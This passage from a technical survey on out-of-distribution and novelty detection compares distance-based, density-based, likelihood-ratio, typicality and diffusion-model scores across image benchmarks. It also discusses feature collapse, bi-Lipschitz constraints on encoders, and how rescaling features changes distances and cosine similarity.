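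A large distance doesn't mean the verdict is uncertain either. Lee and Kang found that very unfamiliar inputs tend to lie in directions where the classes have little spread, which makes σ small. Nine of the 11 common scores they studied were highest for the inputs with the most stable verdicts.

### Near and far novelty

The benchmark suite *OpenOOD* (2022) divides its tests into near tests, where the novel images differ from the training images only in what they show, and far tests, where they also have an obviously different style or come from a different domain. For ImageNet, *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) lists SSB-hard and NINCO as the suite's near collections, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as the far ones.

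*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) builds a harder near test from ImageNet's labelling mistakes. An earlier project had rechecked ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without any of the 1,000 class names. Two annotators examined each of these, using a language model's description, a reverse image search and pictures of the most similar classes. A third joined them when they disagreed. They found 655 images that clearly show something outside the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. Another 962 images showed an ImageNet class, and the remaining 980 were too ambiguous to use.

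They then tested EVA02-L, the most accurate of their eight classifiers, with 21 detectors. These included nearest neighbours, cosine similarity to class means and the Mahalanobis variants, as well as scores based on the classifier's output. The table gives the miss rate of the best detector on each collection:

| Novel images | Kind | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | Far | 1.2% |
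| OpenImage-O | Far | 5.8% |
| NINCO | Near | 16.9% |
| Textures | Far | 21.2% |
| SSB-hard | Near | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Near | 65.0% |

Mahalanobis++ was the best detector on OpenImage-O, NINCO, Textures and Fi-ImageNet-1k. The winning scores are optimistic because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best detector for each collection after seeing the results. But some of the older collections contain images of ImageNet classes, which lowers scores because detectors are penalized for correctly accepting those images. This may partly explain why Textures looks harder than NINCO.

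The 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k has a margin of error of less than 4 percentage points, despite the small number of images. The AUROC on the same images was 84.2%, which looks much better. A score can rank most novel images above most ordinary ones even when the two groups' scores overlap too much for any threshold to work well at a 5% false-alarm rate.

The images are also an extreme case, because the people who originally checked ImageNet's labels had mistaken them for members of a known class. An agent in ordinary use would meet many novelties that are easier to detect.

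#### Kinds of encoder

Encoders differ in how they learn. Supervised encoders learn from class labels, self-supervised encoders learn from images without labels, and vision-language encoders learn to match images with captions. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested all three kinds on Fi-ImageNet-1k:

| Encoder | Training | Best miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | ImageNet labels | 80.2% |
| EVA02-L | Self-supervised, then labels | 65.0% |
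| DINOv3-7B | Self-supervised, with a simple classifier added | 64.4% |
| CLIP-B/16 | Images and captions | 87.0% |
| SigLIP2-g | Images and captions | 71.8% |

In this test, the vision-language encoders compared each new image with the names of the 1,000 classes rather than with stored images, so their experience was in effect a list of words. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports a similar gap on four older collections. The self-supervised encoder DINOv2 with nearest neighbours missed 28.3% of novel images on average, while CLIP with class names missed 42.7%. Both comparisons change the encoder and the score at once, so they do not show that learning from captions produces worse features.

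Larger encoders help most with near novelty. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) varied only the size of frozen DINOv3 encoders. It used a Mahalanobis distance that needs no class labels because it fits a single mean and covariance to all ordinary images. With 200 ImageNet classes as the ordinary images, the AUROC on NINCO rose from 0.700 for the small encoder to 0.800 for the medium one and 0.908 for the large one. On SSB-hard, it rose from 0.714 for the small encoder to 0.865 for the large one. In a far test, with CIFAR-10 as ordinary and photographs of house numbers as novel, the small encoder already scored 0.997 and the large one scored slightly lower, at 0.983.

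The same method works on text. For user requests of a kind missing from the training data, the AUROC was 0.791 with the older language model BERT. With three Qwen3 models, Barkley and colleagues found that it rose from 0.856 for the smallest to 0.903 for the largest. When the novel text came from an entirely different source, BERT did better than any of the Qwen3 models.

These tests mostly use clean, ordinary photographs as the familiar inputs. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) includes a "full-spectrum" setting, in which a detector must accept familiar objects in corrupted images or unusual styles while still rejecting new objects. All the methods it evaluated performed much worse in this setting. A single distance combines changes in image quality or style with changes in the object shown, so a blurred photograph of a known object can end up further from the record than a sharp photograph of an unknown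 one.

#### Comparing with names of things outside the record

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tried giving the vision-language encoders names of things outside the 1,000 classes. The score is then the share of an image's total similarity that goes to the known names, and the image counts as novel if this share is too low. The formula magnifies small differences. For example, if an image has a similarity of 0.28 to the known name "electric ray" and 0.30 to the outside name "Denison barb", and there are no other names, the known name gets only 12% of the total.

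Adding 5,000 dictionary words, chosen to be unlike the known classes, as extra names lowered the average miss rate over eight encoders only from 77.8% to 74.6%. Using about 19,600 language-model-generated close relatives of the known classes instead lowered it to 58.6%. Using the correct names of the 522 kinds of object in the test lowered it to 13.8%, and the best encoder missed only 6.0%.

The feature vectors therefore contain most of the information needed to separate these novelties from the known classes. Distance from past experience does not separate them because an unfamiliar fish can lie as close to the stored classes as an ordinary image does. But the list that worked best requires someone to name the novelties in advance, a closed-world assumption that Boult and colleagues wanted their definitions to avoid.

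## Can an estimate of probability density replace distance?

Density models avoid the need to name novelties in advance. Researchers train such a model on ordinary data alone, and it estimates how concentrated those data are around any given point. The proposal is to call an input x novel if its estimated density p(x) is too low, or equivalently if

$$-\log p(x) > \delta$$

The value p(x) is usually called the likelihood of x. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trace the idea of using it to detect novelty to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop.

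Boult and colleagues' framework permits a density estimate, since a dissimilarity function "may, but need not, be based on probabilistic computations". But their function compares two states, as does the one in Prijatelj and colleagues' simplified version, whereas a density takes only one. To fit a density into the rule, we can define D(w, w̌) as −log p(w̌), which ignores w. The experience then affects D only through the training of p, and taking the minimum over the record has no effect because D is the same for every w. D can also be negative, because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1.

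The two approaches can classify the same image differently. Suppose a camera has recorded a million frames, and one of them shows a deer. Under the distance rule, that one frame is enough to make a second, similar picture of a deer ordinary. A density model would probably give the second picture a low density, because deer are rare in the data. Density models can also miss changes in how often familiar scenes appear. If night scenes went from 10% of the frames to 90%, Boult and colleagues would allow the shift to count as a world novelty, but a density model that scores one frame at a time would miss it because each night frame is still familiar.

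Distance and density are closely related. The distance to the *k*-th nearest stored vector is large where the density is low, and the squared Mahalanobis distance from a single mean is, apart from constants, the negative log of a Gaussian density. Neural density models are meant to estimate density without storing past vectors or assuming a Gaussian distribution.

### Higher likelihood for the wrong images

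Several kinds of neural network can estimate the density of images. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN predicts each pixel value from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities. A normalizing flow such as Glow uses an invertible network *f* to turn an image x into a list of numbers z of the same length, and training pushes these lists towards a standard Gaussian distribution. The log-likelihood is then

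$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

where the second term accounts for how much *f* stretches the space around x.

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on one image collection and calculated the likelihood of images from another. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

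| Training images | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | FashionMNIST, new images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.833 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | CIFAR-10, new images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.389 |

In both cases, the novel images had higher likelihood. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits. A typical house number therefore had about $2^{3300}$ times the density of a typical new CIFAR-10 image. Any threshold that rejected the house numbers would have rejected nearly all the new CIFAR-10 images too.

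The same thing happened with PixelCNN and with variational autoencoders, a third kind of density model. When Glow was trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet, it also gave house numbers higher likelihoods than images from the same dataset. A model trained on house numbers, however, gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than house numbers. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) independently reported the problem with CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

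### High density in a small volume

One explanation is that in spaces with many dimensions, the region of highest density can contain very little of the probability. The probability of landing in a region is its density multiplied by its volume. In a standard Gaussian with *d* dimensions, the density at distance *r* from the centre is proportional to $e^{-r^2/2}$, so it is highest at the centre. But the volume of a thin shell at that distance is proportional to $r^{d-1}$, which is close to zero near the centre. Their product peaks at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$.

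Samples from a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions lie about 55.4 from the centre on average. The standard deviation of this distance is only 0.7, so practically all samples lie between 52 and 59 from the centre. The density at the centre is about $10^{667}$ times that at a typical sample, but in practice no sample lands near the centre.

The region where samples land is called the typical set. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggests that the house numbers have high density but lie outside this set, and points out that a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything like a house number.

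The Gaussian example does not match the trained models exactly. Choi and colleagues measured how far from the centre Glow placed CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and celebrity images. The averages ranged from 42 to 54, so even the ordinary images were, on average, inside the shell at 55.4. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues found that the Gaussian term was slightly lower for the house numbers than for CIFAR-10, as it should be, while the stretching term raised their total. But when they retrained Glow with the same stretching for every image, the house numbers still had the higher likelihood.

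*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* derives an approximate formula for the gap in average log-likelihood between SVHN and CIFAR-10 under a restricted version of Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The gap depends on how much pixel values vary in each collection. The two collections have roughly the same average pixel values, but SVHN's vary less, so the formula gives SVHN the higher likelihood whatever parameter values the model learns. Under a one-dimensional standard Gaussian, for example, the log density averages −1.42 for numbers with the same standard deviation as the model, 1, and −1.04 for numbers with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.5. The less varied numbers score higher because they stay closer to the peak. Making images greyer, which reduces their variation, also raised their likelihood.

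### Simple images and local patterns

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, found that likelihood mostly tracks how simple an image is. They measured complexity by the size of the image after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between this size and the likelihood was below −0.9 across a dozen image collections. They also averaged images of random noise over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour, and the likelihood rose as the blocks grew. They conclude that compressed size alone would perform about the same as the likelihood at detecting novelty.

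Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, traced the problem to background. For an autoregressive model trained on images of clothing, the share of black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its likelihood. Handwritten digits are mostly black background, so the model gave them high likelihoods. The researchers saw a similar effect when they trained a model on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and tested it on classes discovered later. Its likelihoods depended heavily on the percentage of the letters G and C in a sequence, which can be the same in unrelated bacteria.

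*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) examines how flows produce these likelihoods. Each layer of the flows studied predicts some of the pixels from the others, and the likelihood is high when the predictions are accurate. A flow trained on images of clothing predicted the pixels of handwritten digits well, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar in almost any picture.

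The researchers also prove that the training objective does not determine which inputs count as novel. Training maximises the density at the training examples. For any density model, there is another with the same density at every training example and a density as high as you like at any finite set of other points. Both models get the same training score, so which one training finds depends on the design of the network. The flows could separate the collections when the researchers trained them to lower the likelihood of the second one, but this requires examples of the novel inputs.

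### A perfect density model

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that better density models would not solve the problem, because density depends on how the data are described.

Suppose the ordinary data are numbers between 0 and 1 with density p(x) = 2x. Larger numbers are more common, so with a density threshold of 0.5, every x below 0.25 is novel. Now record u = x² instead. This loses no information, since x is the square root of u. The new density is the old one divided by the rate at which u changes with x:

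$$p_u(u) = \frac{p(x)}{|du/dx|} = \frac{2x}{2x} = 1$$

Every value of u is equally dense, so the ranking is gone and no threshold can restore it. With v = x⁴, the density becomes 1/(2x²) and the ranking is reversed:

| x | Density of x | Density of u = x² | Density of v = x⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 1.80 | 1 | 0.62 |

Such changes occur in practice. Image files usually store brightness on a nonlinear scale, and converting the stored values back to the amount of light means raising them to a power of about 2.2, which is close to squaring.

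Le Lan and Dinh propose that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, whether an input counts as novel should not change under any continuous, invertible transformation of the data. Density violates this principle in any number of dimensions. They prove that for almost any ranking of the inputs, some such transformation produces densities in that order, and that it only has to alter one coordinate.

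Holding the shape of the distribution fixed does not help. In two or more dimensions, they show how to swap the densities of any two points without changing the overall distribution. A flow that turned its training data into a perfect Gaussian could therefore still place a particular novel image where an ordinary one should be.

One example is a picture of 15,625 pixels, almost all of them shades of black. About one in 1,000 is white, and about one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. The white pixels occupy a range of colours a thousand times smaller than the black ones, so both have the same density, and only the dark grey pixels have a low density. Yet most people would pick the white pixels as the odd ones out.

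### How far the argument reaches

The argument does not apply to linear changes. In the cart example, changing metres to centimetres reversed which of two states was further from the record. The same change divides every density by 100, so the ranking by density stays the same and only the threshold has to change. This is an advantage of density over Euclidean distance, but it disappears when the change stretches some regions more than others.

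The argument also doesn't apply directly to inputs with a finite number of possible values. If each pixel has one of 256 values, an image has a probability and not just a density, and relabelling the values doesn't change that probability. The PixelCNN that Nalisnick and colleagues tested uses such probabilities, yet it still ranked the house numbers above CIFAR-10, so re-description can't fully explain the failures. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge this limit but add that someone still has to choose which inputs to treat as the same value.

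Le Lan and Dinh also assume that the ordinary data have some density everywhere. If that density were exactly zero at novel inputs, it would stay zero under any smooth re-description with a smooth inverse. A perfect model would then detect every novel input, and the failures would come from poor estimates. They reply that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the images makes the density positive everywhere. This is true, but the density far from the data would be extremely small, and a re-description would have to compress the space enormously to make it large. Their theorems show that such re-descriptions exist, but don't show that cameras or encoders produce them.

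One can also reject their principle. Boult and colleagues define novelty relative to a task, and a task can favour one description over another. If damage to a machine increases with temperature in degrees, the task gives a reason to measure in degrees. Training a density model on images in whatever format they happen to have gives no such reason to prefer that format.

### Likelihood ratios

The ratio of two densities doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because changing coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor at each point. In the example above, if the second density is uniform in x, the ratio is 2x. In terms of u, the ordinary density is 1 and the second is 1/(2x), so the ratio is still 2x.

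The second density is in effect a guess about what novel inputs are like. Using p(x) alone amounts to guessing that they are spread evenly over the space. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that likelihood is the best possible detector when this is true. But inputs spread evenly in x are not spread evenly in u, so the guess depends on whether the inputs are described by x or u.

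Ren and colleagues used a second model as the denominator. They trained it on corrupted copies of the ordinary data, typically with 10% to 20% of the pixels or DNA letters replaced at random. The corruption destroys the specific content but leaves the general background, so dividing by this model should cancel the background's effect. The table gives the AUROC, which is below 0.5 when novel inputs tend to score as more ordinary than the ordinary ones:

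| Ordinary data | Novel data | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| Known bacteria | Bacteria discovered later | 0.626 | 0.755 |

The researchers chose the second model's settings using other novel data, such as black-and-white versions of the CIFAR-10 images. They also showed that simulated novelties can be used for this.

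The bacteria allow a rare check against an independent dissimilarity function. For each new class, Ren and colleagues calculated the smallest genetic distance to any known class, as in the framework's rule. This distance had a correlation of 0.57 with how well the ratio detected the class, compared with 0.12 in the handwriting study. A genetic distance based on DNA statistics may be a better dissimilarity function than hand-designed measures of writing style.

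Serrà and colleagues used a compression program as the second model. Their score is the bits per dimension used to encode an image with the density model, minus the bits per dimension used by the compressor. Suppose an ordinary image takes 3.5 bits per dimension with the density model and 4.5 with the compressor, while an image of a house number takes 2.4 and 2.6. The scores are −1.0 and −0.2, so the house number ranks as more novel even though its likelihood is higher.

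With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950. On CIFAR-100, whose images resemble CIFAR-10's but show other classes, the AUROC rose only from 0.582 to 0.736. Part of that 0.736 is not due to novelty. Serrà and colleagues compared every collection with the training images, and even new CIFAR-10 images, which are not novel, scored 0.618. With PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.535, close to guessing.

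Ratios can also be fragile. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) reports results for house numbers at different levels of brightness. With a second model trained on blurred images, the AUROC fell from 0.995 for the darkest versions to 0.947 at normal brightness and 0.312 for the brightest, although the digits were equally novel in all of them.

### Typicality and ensembles

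Another repair is to call an input novel if its likelihood is unusual in either direction. The typicality test by Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) takes a batch of M inputs and calculates

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H\right|$$

where H is the average of −log p over the training data. The batch counts as novel if the result exceeds a threshold, which they set by drawing many batches from held-out ordinary data.

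With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test detected 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, while wrongly rejecting about 1% of ordinary batches. Larger batches help because averaging reduces random variation. But an agent usually has to judge one state at a time. Kirichenko and colleagues also object that real inputs rarely arrive in batches that are entirely ordinary or entirely novel.

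The typicality test cannot separate ordinary from novel inputs when their likelihoods have the same range. When Glow was trained on celebrity faces, its likelihoods for the faces and for CIFAR-10 images overlapped almost completely. When Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, the test detected only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images per batch. Typicality also depends on which variable describes the inputs. If changing the variable from x to u = x² makes the density uniform, every input has exactly the average log density, so no input is atypical.

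Choi and colleagues instead trained five density models and subtracted the variance of their log-likelihoods from the average, so that an input on which the models disagree scores as more novel. This method detected house numbers well in their experiments, although they say that in theory it shouldn't solve the problem with typical sets. But Nalisnick and colleagues could not replicate the results, and Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.221 for handwritten digits against clothing.

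Some methods keep more than one number per input. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a benchmark on recordings of brain activity, includes *Density of States Estimation*, which combines a flow's likelihood with the two terms that make it up. The method in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a probabilistic circuit, which builds its density from many small parts, and keeps the likelihood at every part instead of only the final value. This method judges batches, so it has the same practical limitation as the typicality test.

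### Densities of features

If likelihoods reflect pixel statistics, one remedy is to fit the density model to feature vectors instead. Kirichenko and colleagues ran CIFAR-10, celebrity faces and house numbers through EfficientNet, an encoder trained on ImageNet, and trained a separate flow on each collection's 1,792-dimensional feature vectors. The flows trained on faces or house numbers detected the other two collections almost perfectly. The flow trained on CIFAR-10 now gave house numbers a lower average likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, but it separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.73. Since 1,792 is more than half of the original 3,072 dimensions, the improvement can't be due mainly to the reduction in dimensions.

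The choice of encoder may matter more than the flexibility of the density model. On the same pair of collections, Barkley and colleagues' single Gaussian was almost perfect even with their smallest encoder. This shows that a simple density can be enough when the features are good, but not that a Gaussian is better than a flow, because the two were used with different encoders.

Feature densities can also indicate when a classifier will fail. Shao, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, modelled the features of a classifier and found that the classifier tended to misclassify inputs whose features had low probability. These included ordinary test images, so a low density does not always mean that an input is novel.

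Le Lan and Dinh show that their argument applies even to features that contain only information relevant to the task, because one can stretch those features unevenly too. As with distance, the density estimate measures agent novelty.

### Diffusion models

Most recent work uses diffusion models, the kind behind many image generators. Training adds noise to images and teaches a network to remove it. As *SCOPED* (2025) explains, the network learns the direction in which the log density rises fastest at many noise levels. This direction reflects fine detail when there is little noise and only coarse structure when there is a lot.

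Diffusion models can also provide likelihoods, but *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that image complexity strongly affects these too, especially the part of the likelihood that comes from low noise levels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) makes the same criticism of the exact likelihoods that some diffusion models allow.

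Researchers have therefore looked for other scores, and a common one is reconstruction error, the difference between an original image and the model's output after noise is added and the model removes it. This score assumes that the model restores ordinary images more accurately than novel ones. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) points out that the model can restore novel images equally well or better, much as Kirichenko's flows predicted the pixels of unfamiliar digits. It adds a measure of how sensitive the network's internal features are, which remains informative in such cases. Combining the two measures improved the average AUROC by about 6 percentage points over the strongest earlier methods.

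*EigenScore* (2025) uses the model's uncertainty instead. Many clean images could have produced a given noisy one, and the method measures how much those candidates vary. A model trained on ordinary data produces a wider spread when the original image is novel.

Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, use a flow to turn a single input into what should be Gaussian noise, then test for departures from such noise that the likelihood misses. For example, a list of 3,072 numbers that alternates between 1 and −1 has a length of about 55.4, so its density and distance from the centre are both typical, but no Gaussian sample would look like it. Kirichenko and colleagues had earlier noticed that the outlines of novel images remained visible in the noise their flows produced.

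Bomatter and colleagues report that their test works on single inputs, strictly controls the false-alarm rate and is not biased by image complexity. It thus avoids the main practical faults of the likelihood and typicality tests. Its results still depend on the particular flow that training produces. By Le Lan and Dinh's second theorem, another flow could map the same data to Gaussian noise just as perfectly, yet place a given novel input among the typical samples.

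## Do distances in a learned space describe the world or the encoder?

A distance between feature vectors depends only on the information the encoder kept from its input. If an encoder turns two photographs into the same vector, every score calculated from that vector is the same for both, whatever formula or threshold is used. In their study of human activities, Prijatelj and colleagues apply the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. If the encoder stays frozen, its features must already contain the information needed to distinguish future classes.

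### Feature collapse

Training a classifier gives an encoder no reason to keep information that doesn't help predict the label. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "feature collapse" for cases where an encoder gives novel inputs the same features as ordinary ones. In the paper's example, an input consists of two numbers that normally stay within a few units of zero, and the label depends only on the sign of the first. The best classifier ignores the second number, and an encoder that has learned to do the same gives the input (1, 1000) the features of an ordinary input.

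Whether this is a mistake depends on what the second number means. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that a doctor would want to know about a very abnormal medical reading, but if the number is the temperature on a distant planet, the model is right to ignore it. The training data are the same in both cases, so they can't determine which differences count. Someone has to decide that, and Boult and colleagues use the dissimilarity function to specify it.

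Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) produced collapse with real images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so the dogs' feature vectors almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

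*Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) compares two small networks on a toy problem and finds that they classify equally well, although one has collapsed features. It concludes that test accuracy alone cannot reveal feature collapse.

### Forcing the encoder to preserve distances

The usual remedy is to require that distances between feature vectors stay roughly in proportion to distances between inputs. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, write the requirement as

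$$L_1\, d(x,x') \;\le\; \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \;\le\; L_2\, d(x,x')$$

for two positive constants and some distance *d* between inputs. This is the two-sided Lipschitz (or bi-Lipschitz) condition. The upper bound keeps tiny changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. The lower bound rules out collapse, because inputs that differ must get different vectors. An encoder that gives every input the same vector satisfies the upper bound perfectly, so the upper bound is not enough by itself.

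The condition can prevent collapse and still let the encoder change which stored example is nearest. Suppose $L_1$ is 0.5 and $L_2$ is 2. Two inputs that are 10 apart can end up 5 to 20 apart in the learned space, and two that are 30 apart can end up 15 to 60 apart. The closer pair could therefore end up 20 apart and the more distant pair 15 apart. The condition guarantees the order of two distances only when one is more than $L_2/L_1 = 4$ times the other.

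Three methods from 2020 and 2021 apply the condition in different ways. DUQ, by van Amersfoort and colleagues, classifies an input by its distance to a centre for each class. Training penalises the network when its output responds too strongly or too weakly to small changes in the input. When CIFAR-10 images were treated as ordinary and images of house numbers as novel, the penalty raised the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927 and lowered the accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.2% to 93.2%. The researchers call their explanation of why the penalty helps speculative, because it acts along only one direction at each point and collapse in the others remains mathematically possible.

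Liu and colleagues' method, SNGP, uses spectral normalisation, which limits how far each layer's weights can stretch a vector. It also relies on residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If the layer itself multiplies distances by at most α, with α below 1, then the sum multiplies them by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. SNGP then puts a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, on top of the resulting features.

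Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, kept the spectral normalisation and replaced the rest with a Gaussian density for each class, fitted after training. They compared this method, DDU, with the others on the same type of network:

| Method, trained on CIFAR-10 | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, uncertainty of its output | 0.944 | 0.894 |
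| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 |
| Five classifiers combined | 0.977 | 0.921 |

An ordinary classifier did about as well as DUQ and SNGP on the house numbers, so the condition alone doesn't make a good detector.

The guarantee also weakens with depth. If α is 0.5, ten residual layers can shrink a distance to a thousandth or stretch it 58-fold. The theorem then guarantees that two distances keep their order only if one is at least 59,000 times the other. Trained networks may preserve distances far better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

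An encoder with fewer features than inputs cannot satisfy the lower bound everywhere. For example, any continuous map from a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 pixel values to 512 features must send some different inputs to the same vector. The bound can hold on a lower-dimensional set, such as the surface near which natural images lie, and Liu and colleagues state it for such a set. However, a novel image may lie off that surface.

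The most serious difficulty with the condition is its input distance, *d*. Liu and colleagues assume that *d* is a "suitable metric", such as how similar two sentences are in meaning. But Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that spectral normalisation corresponds to Euclidean distance, which for images means comparing pixels, and that a good input distance is hard to choose for such data. Liu and colleagues reply that the two bounds together usually lead a network to preserve meaningful differences and ignore meaningless ones. The inequality doesn't guarantee this, though it may happen in practice. To guarantee that feature distances reflect a meaningful dissimilarity, one would need to have that dissimilarity before training.

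#### Later tests

Later work gives the constraints modest support. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that they reduce collapse, but attributed most of the effect to residual connections, which many networks already have. Training the network to reconstruct its input, a common alternative, did not prevent collapse. Postels and colleagues found that the strength of some constraints correlated only weakly with how well a network detected novel inputs.

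DUQ's penalty was also hard to use on larger problems. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that a bigger network trained with it on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet never reached reasonable quality, and uses spectral normalisation instead.

Recent results are mixed too. In *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025), a two-sided constraint beat the other constraints tested at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. On recordings of brain activity, *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) found no significant difference between applying DDU's normalisation to one layer and to all layers. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) added spectral normalisation and a residual connection to a small network trained on five of the CIFAR-10 classes. A detector that used class labels then scored 0.628 on house numbers,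 up from 0.544, where 0.5 is chance. A detector that used no labels still ranked the house numbers as less novel than the ordinary images. The paper attributes that detector's success or failure to the quality of the features, not their smoothness.

The most favourable recent result is for tabular data. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) generated the target values themselves, so they could calculate how uncertain a predictor should be at each point. Of 17 methods, SNGP was one of the two whose estimates came closest to the calculated uncertainty. The inputs were a modest number of measured quantities, and distances between these are much easier to defend than distances between pixels.

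### The same outputs with different distances

Now suppose that the encoder loses nothing. Its distances can still be arbitrary, because a network's outputs do not determine them.

The layer after the encoder multiplies the feature vector *h* by a matrix of weights, W. Take any invertible matrix A, replace *h* with A*h*, and replace W with WA⁻¹. The next layer now computes

$$(WA^{-1})(Ah) = Wh$$

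which is what it computed before. The network gives the same answer to every input, so no test of its answers can tell the two versions apart. The distances between feature vectors, however, have changed.

Let A be diag(1, 10), which leaves the first feature alone and multiplies the second by 10. A new input has its feature vector at the origin, and the record holds two examples:

| Stored example | Distance before | Vector after | Distance after |
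|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | (3, 0) | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 10) | 10 |

The nearest neighbour was (0, 1) and is now (3, 0). With a threshold of 2, the input was ordinary and is now novel. As in the cart example, changing the scale reversed the order of the distances.

Mahalanobis distance is unaffected by this change, or by a change of units, because A also transforms the covariance matrix. If the two features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, then (3, 0) is 1.5 standard deviations from the origin and (0, 1) is 2. After the change, the standard deviations are 2 and 5, and the distances are still 1.5 and 2. Müller and Hein's variant is affected, because it first divides each vector by its length, which depends on A. Plain Mahalanobis distance is protected only against linear changes. A network could also transform its features nonlinearly and undo the transformation in later layers,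 much as Le Lan and Dinh re-described their data to change its density.

#### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity can also change when dimensions are rescaled by different amounts. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71. Multiplying both by diag(1, 10) gives (1, 0) and (1, 10), which have a cosine of 0.10.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) works through this question for recommender systems. These models learn a vector for each user and each item, such as a film, and predict the user's interest in the item from the dot product of their vectors. Engineers then often use the cosine between two items' vectors to measure how alike the items are.

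The meaning of that cosine depends on regularisation, the penalty that training places on large values. Steck and colleagues compare two common penalties, one of which applies only to the product of the user and item matrices. Stretching a coordinate of the item vectors and shrinking the same coordinate of the user vectors by the same factor leaves that product unchanged, so every such rescaling is an equally good solution. In the extreme case where the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, one of these solutions gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero, yet predicts just as well as the others.

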